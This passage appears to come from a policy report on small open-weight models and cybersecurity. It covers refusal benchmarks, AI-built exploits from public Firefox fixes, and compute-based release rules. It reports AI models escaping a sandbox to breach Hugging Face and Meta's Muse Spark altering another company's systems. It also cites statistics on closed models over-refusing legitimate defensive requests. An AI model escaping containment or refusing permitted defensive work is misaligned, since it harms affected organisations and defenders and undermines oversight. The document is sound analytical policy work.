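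Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). So an open model had helped to investigate an attack carried out by closed models.

The newsletter article *When Guardrails Go Wrong* blames excessive guardrails for the closed models' failure. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised having a capable model tested and ready before an incident.

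Closed providers could solve part of the problem by loosening their filters for defenders whose identity they have checked. Some already do, but *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that Anthropic's programme didn't cover its Fable 5 model. Fable 5 users also had to let Anthropic log their conversations and have people review them, which many companies couldn't accept for data containing customers' details and passwords. PromptArmor adds that running a model privately doesn't remove worries about hidden backdoors or where the model came from.

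The evidence from the breach also concerns a large model, GLM-5.2, whose 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB at 4 bits each. A reader asked under Hugging Face's post whether Qwen3.6-27B would be enough for a victim with less hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop AI computers. Those cost less than a server, but the reply didn't address whether the smaller model would be enough.

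### How models sort defensive from offensive requests

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help defenders without helping attackers. The models received three requests about each of 430 software vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit.

Every request for an explanation counted as safe, and every request for an exploit counted as risky. Proofs of concept are harder to classify because some may only crash a program while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts therefore rated how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving each one. They judged 157 to be lower-risk and 273 higher-risk. Together with the explanations and exploits, this made 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

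| Model | Type | Lower-risk proofs of concept refused | Higher-risk proofs of concept refused | Risky requests completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 93% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | closed | 4% | 13% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | almost none | almost none | 59–64% |

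The last column covers only the requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The lower figure is less damning than it looks. A model that explained every flaw and refused every proof of concept would still refuse

157 ÷ 587 ≈ 27% of the safe requests,

and GPT-6 Astra did almost exactly that. Whether this is too cautious depends on where one draws the line, and any two experts put a proof of concept on the same side of it only 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to defend, because its figures imply that it also refused about half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

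Stating a legitimate purpose didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added explanations, such as that the user worked on a company's security team or had permission to test a client's system. With these explanations, Opus 5.5 carried out safe requests less often, while GPT-5.6 Terra carried out risky ones more often.

The open models completed 62–68% of the safe requests, more than any closed model, but did almost as well on the risky ones. Opus 5.5 succeeded 78% of the time when it agreed to help, so greater ability doesn't explain the open models' lead on safe requests. The providers' separate filters and automatic switches to weaker models accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. If a provider could reliably identify defenders, it could therefore make a closed model much more useful to them without retraining the model.

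Each model had only one attempt at each request, and the results don't show how a model that runs on one GPU would behave.

### Small models built for defence

Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, has built some of the smallest models for this work. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, that search a project's code for flaws. The largest needs about 6 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, so it can run on a laptop. Cisco started from IBM's published small models and trained them further on a single server with eight data-centre GPUs.

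In Cisco's test, a model received a general description of a type of flaw and could use 15 commands to look through a real project. It then had to name the files that contained the flaw. The score combines the share of named files that were correct with the share of flawed files the model found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model or tool | Total parameters | Score over 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | closed, not published | 0.229 |
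| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 0.101 |
| Semgrep, a conventional scanner | none | 0.086 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 0.070 |

Running all 500 tasks cost less than $1 with Antares-3B, about $12.50 with GLM-5.2 and $141 with GPT-5.5. The difference matters to a company that wants to rescan its code after every change. The comparison with Semgrep shows what the model adds to a tool defenders already have.

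All the scores are low, however. On average, Antares-3B found only 22% of the flawed files, and 30% of the files it named were correct. It scored 0.828 on very small projects but less than 0.04 on the most complex quarter of the tasks. Cisco also designed the test. Every project in it contained a flaw, so it doesn't measure false alarms on sound code, which have been a serious weakness of small models. Cisco presents Antares as a way to speed up the first pass of a review, not as a replacement for human reviewers (SiliconANGLE).

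Vijay and colleagues accept that attackers could use Antares too. Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026) reports that Cisco kept Antares-3B for its own products and offered the two smaller models only to people it had verified as defenders. The licence also forbids offensive use. But Antares-3B scored only slightly higher than the released 1-billion-parameter model, and a verified user could share the weights with others.

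Small models can also help with analysis that doesn't involve searching code. Cisco reports that its Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, which fits on a consumer graphics card, scored 0.753 at tracing vulnerabilities to their underlying cause, compared with 0.672 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 Nano. Cisco's model did slightly worse than GPT-5 Nano on a test of reasoning about threats.

### Why equal access need not mean equal benefit

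If attackers and defenders have the same model, they don't necessarily gain equally from it. A defender has to find a flaw, repair it, check that the repair breaks nothing else and get it onto every affected machine. An attacker needs one flaw that somebody hasn't repaired. Suppose a company has 50 serious flaws and an independent 95% chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that it fixes them all is

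0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 8%.

A model can speed up finding and fixing flaws much more easily than it can speed up installing the fixes, which may have to wait, for example, until a hospital has a quiet night to restart its systems. A published fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines.

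### Turning Firefox's fixes into exploits

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open model could exploit this gap in Firefox, whose maker, Mozilla, publishes fixes in its source code before shipping them to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Epoch AI gave the model, GLM-5.3, only what was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours per attempt. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full report, says the model had a few simple tools and worked without help after an initial instruction.

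The model built web pages that could take a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases current between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours.

The price of roughly $1,000 per release leaves out most of the project's cost. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal wouldn't need to repeat all of this work, but would probably pay for some failed attempts. For the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which KIberblick reports the model rediscovered in every attempt. After Epoch AI reported the flaw, Mozilla fixed it in the next release, which should make similar attacks harder.

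The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They don't say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

GLM-5.3 is a large model. Even its lighter Flash version has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would need about 160 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, estimates that the hardware to run Flash at home costs $5,000 to $15,000. Epoch AI rented access instead and described its work as a security exercise. None of the providers it used, including Z.ai, refused or blocked the work.

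Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, also built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Keeping source code secret therefore gives only partial protection. Anthropic notes that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Neither its experiment nor Epoch AI's tested these steps.

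### Who can patch in time?

The danger from a published fix depends on two delays:

days exposed = days until installation − days an attacker needs to build an exploit.

The median delay before release was 19 days for the Firefox fixes that Anthropic studied. Firefox has since moved to roughly weekly updates. The table compares these delays with the 43-day median that Verizon reported for organisations fixing known flaws. It assumes that a slow attacker needs 30 days, a fast attacker needs 2 days, and browser users install each update immediately.

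| Who is patching | Days until installation | Days exposed to a slow attacker | Days exposed to a fast attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox user with weekly updates | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Firefox user with the earlier median delay | 19 | 0 | 17 |
| Organisation at Verizon's median | 43 | 13 | 41 |

Faster exploits make everyone less safe in this example, but a browser maker can nearly eliminate its users' exposure by shipping updates sooner. Ament and colleagues also recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. Secrecy may be hard to keep, though. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw.

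People who think open models will restore the balance between attackers and defenders expect defenders to find most flaws first. Developers know their own code and can scan it before release with the same model an attacker would use. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that was repaired before release, or learn about it from a published fix. This works best for well-maintained software with automatic updates. For example, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent Mozilla the flaws its model had found with suggested fixes, and Mozilla soon began distributing updates.

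That model was closed, as were the models used in most of the large repair efforts of 2026. Even AISLE's cheap scan of FreeBSD used a closed model. There is good evidence that open models can find flaws, but much less that they have sped up repairs across widely used software. Faster repair also creates a problem for people who update slowly, because every published fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. If a developer doubles the number of fixes and its customers still take six weeks to install them, those customers may be worse off for a while.

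An attack in late August shows that schools are among those likely to suffer. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z, describes how one person used hundreds of AI agents to attack print-management software. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, though not necessarily a small one.

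The schools could have downloaded an open model as easily as the attacker did, but it would have helped them only if they also had someone to run it and install the fixes within four days. Even prompt patching isn't always enough. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws of October 12 hours before a fix existed.

Routers and phones are harder to protect than browsers because updates for them often take weeks or months to arrive, and some devices never get any. In its case for openness, Hugging Face acknowledges that most older software built into devices is closed and no longer maintained, and that AI is making such code easier to read. An open model might let an outsider find a flaw in an abandoned router, but the owner usually can't install a repair that the manufacturer hasn't issued, and so has to disconnect or replace the router. Many schools and small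 organisations would need subsidies to do that on a large scale.

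## Which models do release rules cover?

The European Union, California and New York decide which models their rules cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The US government's current policy and AI companies' own frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do. In practice, both approaches leave out most small open-weight models, and none of the rules described here requires a developer to get permission before publishing one.

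### The European Union

The EU's AI Act creates two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. All must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list offensive hacking among the possible risks.

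The Act gives no number for the lower level, but in guidelines from July 2025 the European Commission treats training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. For the higher level, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has abilities advanced enough to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

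The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers evidence such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and how widely businesses use the model. But the model's abilities or impact must match those of the most advanced models. A small model a year behind the most advanced ones would probably fail on ability, so the Commission would have to designate it based on impact. The Act measures impact partly by whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download a file don't have to register.

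The Act exempts open-source models from most of the documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and they lose the exemption altogether if the model poses systemic risk. In 2025, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* called the term "free and open-source" ambiguous. A strict reading that required developers to release their training data would exclude most open-weight models, while a loose reading might let dangerous ones escape scrutiny. The Act's wording favours the looser reading, since it doesn't require developers to release the training data. It requires public weights, information about the model's design and use, and a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. However, the Commission's guidelines rule out licences with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use.

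The exemption matters less for hacking risk than the threshold does. It waives documents that describe the model to regulators and to companies that build on it. Below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, even the developer of a closed model, which doesn't qualify for the exemption, has no duty under these provisions to test it for hacking ability.

According to the same paper, the Act does apply to foreign developers whenever their models become available in the EU, for instance on Hugging Face. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open models after release. It therefore encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

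### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's figure. The total includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report on it. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident can be a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

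SB 53 counts publishing weights as a release and doesn't exempt open models. It requires disclosure but doesn't let the state stop a release. It also excludes risk from information that is already available to the public in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion would cover a model that only repeats a security advisory, but probably not one that uses the advisory to break into a machine.

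New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three states.

All these duties depend on the individual model as well as the company. Google is large enough to meet the revenue test, and the training compute for its most capable closed models may well exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But if Google publishes a small Gemma model trained with less compute than that, SB 53 doesn't require a report on that release.

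### Where small models fall

A rough estimate of training compute needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

For every token in the training text, the computer does about two operations per active parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The formula covers the long first stage of training, and any later stages add to the total.

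Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models gives a training set of about 36 trillion tokens. The family includes a model with 32 billion parameters and another with 30 billion in total but only 3 billion active. Stored at 4 bits, either fits on a good consumer graphics card. Their training compute was roughly

6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and

6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

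The table compares them with two other open models. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and its developer, Moonshot AI, reports training it on 15.5 trillion tokens. For gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI published the training time instead of a token count, 2.1 million GPU-hours on H100s. The compute estimate for that model assumes that each H100 did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

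| Model | Hardware needed at 4 bits | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10<sup>23</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>25</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | one consumer card | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 69 times | 69% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | one consumer card | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6.5 times | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | one 80 GB data-centre card | about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30 times | 30% | 3% |
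| Kimi K2 | server with about eight data-centre cards | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 30 times | 30% | 3% |

All four models count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. None meets the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk or California's definition of a frontier model. Qwen3-32B comes closest, and would pass the EU threshold if it were trained on 52 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. The version with 3 billion active parameters would need about 556 trillion tokens, so a model like it is unlikely to pass the threshold in ordinary training.

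Training compute is also a poor guide to who can run a model. Kimi K2 needs a server, yet it took less than half as much compute to train as Qwen3-32B, which runs on a gaming card. K2's successor, Kimi K3, has 104 billion active parameters. It would reach the EU threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations with about 16 trillion training tokens, barely more than K2 used, so it is probably above that threshold. Reaching California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would take about 160 trillion tokens. California's law may therefore not cover K3, even though it completed one of AISI's network attacks, unless its later training used an unusual amount of compute.

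### What training compute misses

A model can become much more dangerous with little additional training compute, for example through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. Alibaba compared two ways of improving its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and brought the model's score on a set of contest mathematics problems to 67.6%, while distillation from a larger model took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought it to 74.4%. At the same assumed speed as before, 1,800 GPU-hours is about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 0.15% of the compute used in the small model's original training.

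The Act's recitals count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's total. They don't mention the computing used to train the larger model, which gave the smaller one much of its ability. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in a bill it passed in June 2025, which treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. An 1,800-hour run would cost a few thousand dollars, far below that threshold.

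Fine-tuning by other people is even harder for release rules to cover. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Qwen3-32B, a third is about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Wei and colleagues improved a model of the same size using eight GPU-hours, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which is roughly 200,000 times less.

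A better harness doesn't add to the count either, although Probst and colleagues found that combining one with a hint could greatly improve a small model's results.

Nor do the laws count computing that people spend while using a model. Producing or reading a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a 32-billion-parameter model handled 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt at its 32-step range, it would use about

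2 × 32 billion × 100 million = 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP,

which is a millionth of its training compute. An attacker could make a thousand such attempts and still use only a tenth of a percent of what the training took.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every 6 to 8 months, as estimates for general ability suggest, then after two years a developer could match a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP model using between 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The lower figure is about the amount used to train the smaller Qwen3 model.

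### Why legislators still use it

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known defence of compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that training compute should be a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and should not by itself determine what a developer must do. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists. The calculation costs almost nothing, and its result is harder to dispute than a test score, which depends on the test harness and on how hard the testers tried. A threshold also spares thousands of small companies and university groups from any paperwork.

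Legislators can also change the thresholds. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new law, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

In a critique of compute thresholds published the same year, AI researcher Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* accepts compute as a rough proxy for risk, but warns that a rigid threshold can catch inefficient, harmless models while missing efficient, dangerous ones. It recommends adjusting the compute-based result for what a model demonstrably can or can't do.

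The defence is convincing for closed frontier models, because companies still train them with enormous amounts of compute and a high threshold rarely misses one. It is weaker for small models. To cover Qwen3-30B-A3B, the EU would have to lower its systemic-risk threshold from 10<sup>25</sup> to below 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. That is close to the 10<sup>23</sup> at which a model counts as general-purpose, so the threshold would cover a large share of general-purpose models, including many with no unusual hacking ability. Regulators would then need another way to decide which of them to test.

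### US federal policy before Mythos

American federal policy also began with a compute threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also called for advice on open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024 the NTIA replied that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them in future. It recommended that the government first collect evidence, partly by standardising audits and, if appropriate, making them compulsory.

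Little of this survived. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Biden administration had published an export rule on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, so it would have covered fewer closed models as stronger open models were released. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, before companies had to comply. Two months later, its AI plan called for developers to make open-weight models freely available for anyone to download and modify, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

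### From compute to a secret benchmark

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed the administration's approach to closed models. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". There is no compute threshold. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

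A test of ability measures the danger more directly than training compute does. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls it a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order provided. Such a test could also apply to a small model, since the definition in Trump's order doesn't mention size or whether the weights are public.

The framework that followed in August ruled out that possibility. The White House didn't publish it, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on it, that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. The framework didn't clearly define the last two conditions. It also stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. A small open-weight model therefore fails at least two of the conditions, because its weights are public and its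 abilities aren't state of the art.

Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level abilities. That change might eventually have covered the next Kimi model, but still not one that runs on a gaming graphics card. It is unclear whether the change happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

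#### How voluntary the framework is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a wider launch in July.

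In an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, Conner argued that these events made the framework voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement about its launch supports his main point, that the government was influencing when a company could release a model.

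Anthropic could obey the directive by disabling two models on its own servers. If Alibaba had received the same directive about Qwen3, it could only have stopped distributing the model's files, because it had no way to disable copies that people had already downloaded.

#### Chinese open models

Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to cooperate voluntarily with Washington. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration had also considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another option was to put the developers on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access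 unless the government granted a licence.

Restrictions on hosting could limit the use of large models but would do little to limit the use of small models that people run at home. Axios reported in August that the administration had not settled on an approach.

Congress has considered wider powers over model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give the federal government that power and override state AI laws. In the House, the proposed FRONTIER Act would scale a developer's duties to its size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors said it focused on only a handful of companies, which suggests it would leave out most developers of small models too.

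### Britain and China

Britain has one of the most active government testing programmes, but AISI is not a regulator and can't stop a company from publishing a model. When Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in July 2025, the country had no legal framework aimed at open weights. They expected a bill similar to parts of the EU's AI Act that year.

China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected abilities. The rules govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so it isn't clear that they apply to weights that a Chinese company posts on a foreign website. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which it described as its own decision, made for safety reasons.

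### What company frameworks cover

A developer's own policy may require tests that the law does not. Many large AI companies have published safety frameworks since a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the company must add the safeguards it chose in advance, and for the highest thresholds it may not release the model at all. Nearly all the frameworks have a threshold for hacking.

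A capability threshold doesn't depend on how a developer made a model, so it avoids the problems that distillation and better algorithms cause for compute limits. But it is only as reliable as the tests used to measure capability. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models, since someone may later combine the model with a better harness than the testers had.

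The thresholds are also high. In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Meta's February 2025 framework describes outcomes such as a fully automated takeover of a corporate network protected according to best practice. If a model would significantly help someone achieve such an outcome, Meta won't release it until the company has reduced the risk.

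The Toronto worm's model would probably be acceptable under the descriptions of whole attacks, because the machines it attacked were all vulnerable and had no security software. A small model might do a lot of damage across thousands of badly maintained networks without being able to break into a well-protected one. The second half of OpenAI's definition could apply to such a model, depending on whether known flaws count and how reliably the model has to exploit them.

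#### Clauses about what is already available

Several frameworks let a company consider marginal risk, and Meta's thresholds depend on it directly. A model reaches the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so one that matches existing tools doesn't qualify. Meta used similar reasoning when it compared Code World Model with three open models already public and cleared it for release.

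OpenAI's clause lets it relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a model with "High" or greater ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

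These clauses are reasonable for a single company, which would gain little safety by withholding something that everyone already has. But once a developer has published a dangerous model's weights, every other developer with such a clause can cite that model indefinitely. A closed competitor, by contrast, might later add safeguards or withdraw its model, which could restore the original standard.

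The frameworks are voluntary, apart from the publication and reporting duties in laws such as SB 53, and companies apply them unevenly. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models, then the Llama 4 series, without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Mistral, a French developer of open models, had published only a method for moderating users' requests. One company can therefore release, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. Small models add to this problem because far more developers can afford to make or modify them, and many have no framework.

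## What could regulation do about small models?

Anyone who wants to regulate small models has to cope with how many there are. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models. An open model has also often gone through several rounds of modification by people in different countries, as Casper and colleagues point out. Copying one is easy. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits takes up 15 GB, so a connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in

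15 × 8,000 ÷ 100 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

At that speed Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours, and whoever obtained it would still need a cluster to run it. Most proposals for regulating open models are designed for large ones like K3, and some would be much less effective for a file a hundred times smaller.

### Free release with monitoring

The least restrictive option is to let developers publish what they like while the government tests the published models, collects reports of attacks and tracks how far small models trail the frontier. The NTIA recommended something similar in 2024. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also warned the US government against broad restrictions on open models, according to a September article in Lawfare. The Business Software Alliance made a similar plea in December, arguing that these models lower costs across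 many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Some in Congress would go further and encourage open releases. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. Such warnings might influence a company choosing a model, but they would do little to deter criminals.

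The main weakness of monitoring is that if officials discover a published model is dangerous, they can't recall the copies already downloaded. The findings could still influence the next release and show where to spend money on defence, and governments currently publish very little about what small models can do.

An institute that already has the staff and a good harness could fill that gap cheaply by adding the leading small models to its tests. At DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices, the ten runs that AISI gives each model on its 32-step range cost about $12, and a small model's runs would probably cost less. Staff time and the harness would cost far more than the computing.

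### Compulsory tests before release

A stricter rule would make developers test a model before publishing it, and forbid publication if its hacking ability exceeded a set level. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on models' abilities, with independent assessment and evaluations that models must pass before deployment (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that such rules should cover open models, and that Chinese models should face the same compulsory safety tests as any others (MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*).

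MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds that publishing the weights is a business decision that shouldn't excuse a developer from reducing the risks. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got out of a security test through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which MacCarthy sees as no reason to test it less strictly.

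A trigger based on ability has a practical drawback, because developers have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Full tests for every small model would be impossible, so a regulator would have to start with a cheap automated screen. Suppose developers publish 1,000 new small models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and the screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would send

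9 + 0.05 × 990 ≈ 59 models

for full testing, which seems manageable. But one dangerous model would get through, and nobody could recall it.

Critics also say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the protections of closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them, and that this is no reason to leave protections out. This reply is weak for small models, because the developer of a closed model can at least detect some of this and respond. A better answer is to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the result then doesn't depend on whether users leave them in place.

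The test would also have to assume a realistic attacker. Zhang proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Someone using a small model may have little money but plenty of time, since a gaming computer can run for months. A test that allows only a few short runs would underestimate what that person could do.

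In the United States, courts might strike down compulsory approval. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect model weights, yet they classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a government ban imposed before publication. American courts rarely accept prior restraints on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. A rule on small models would probably face more of these challenges than a rule on frontier models, because it would apply to universities and individuals as well as a few large companies.

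### Staged release and early access

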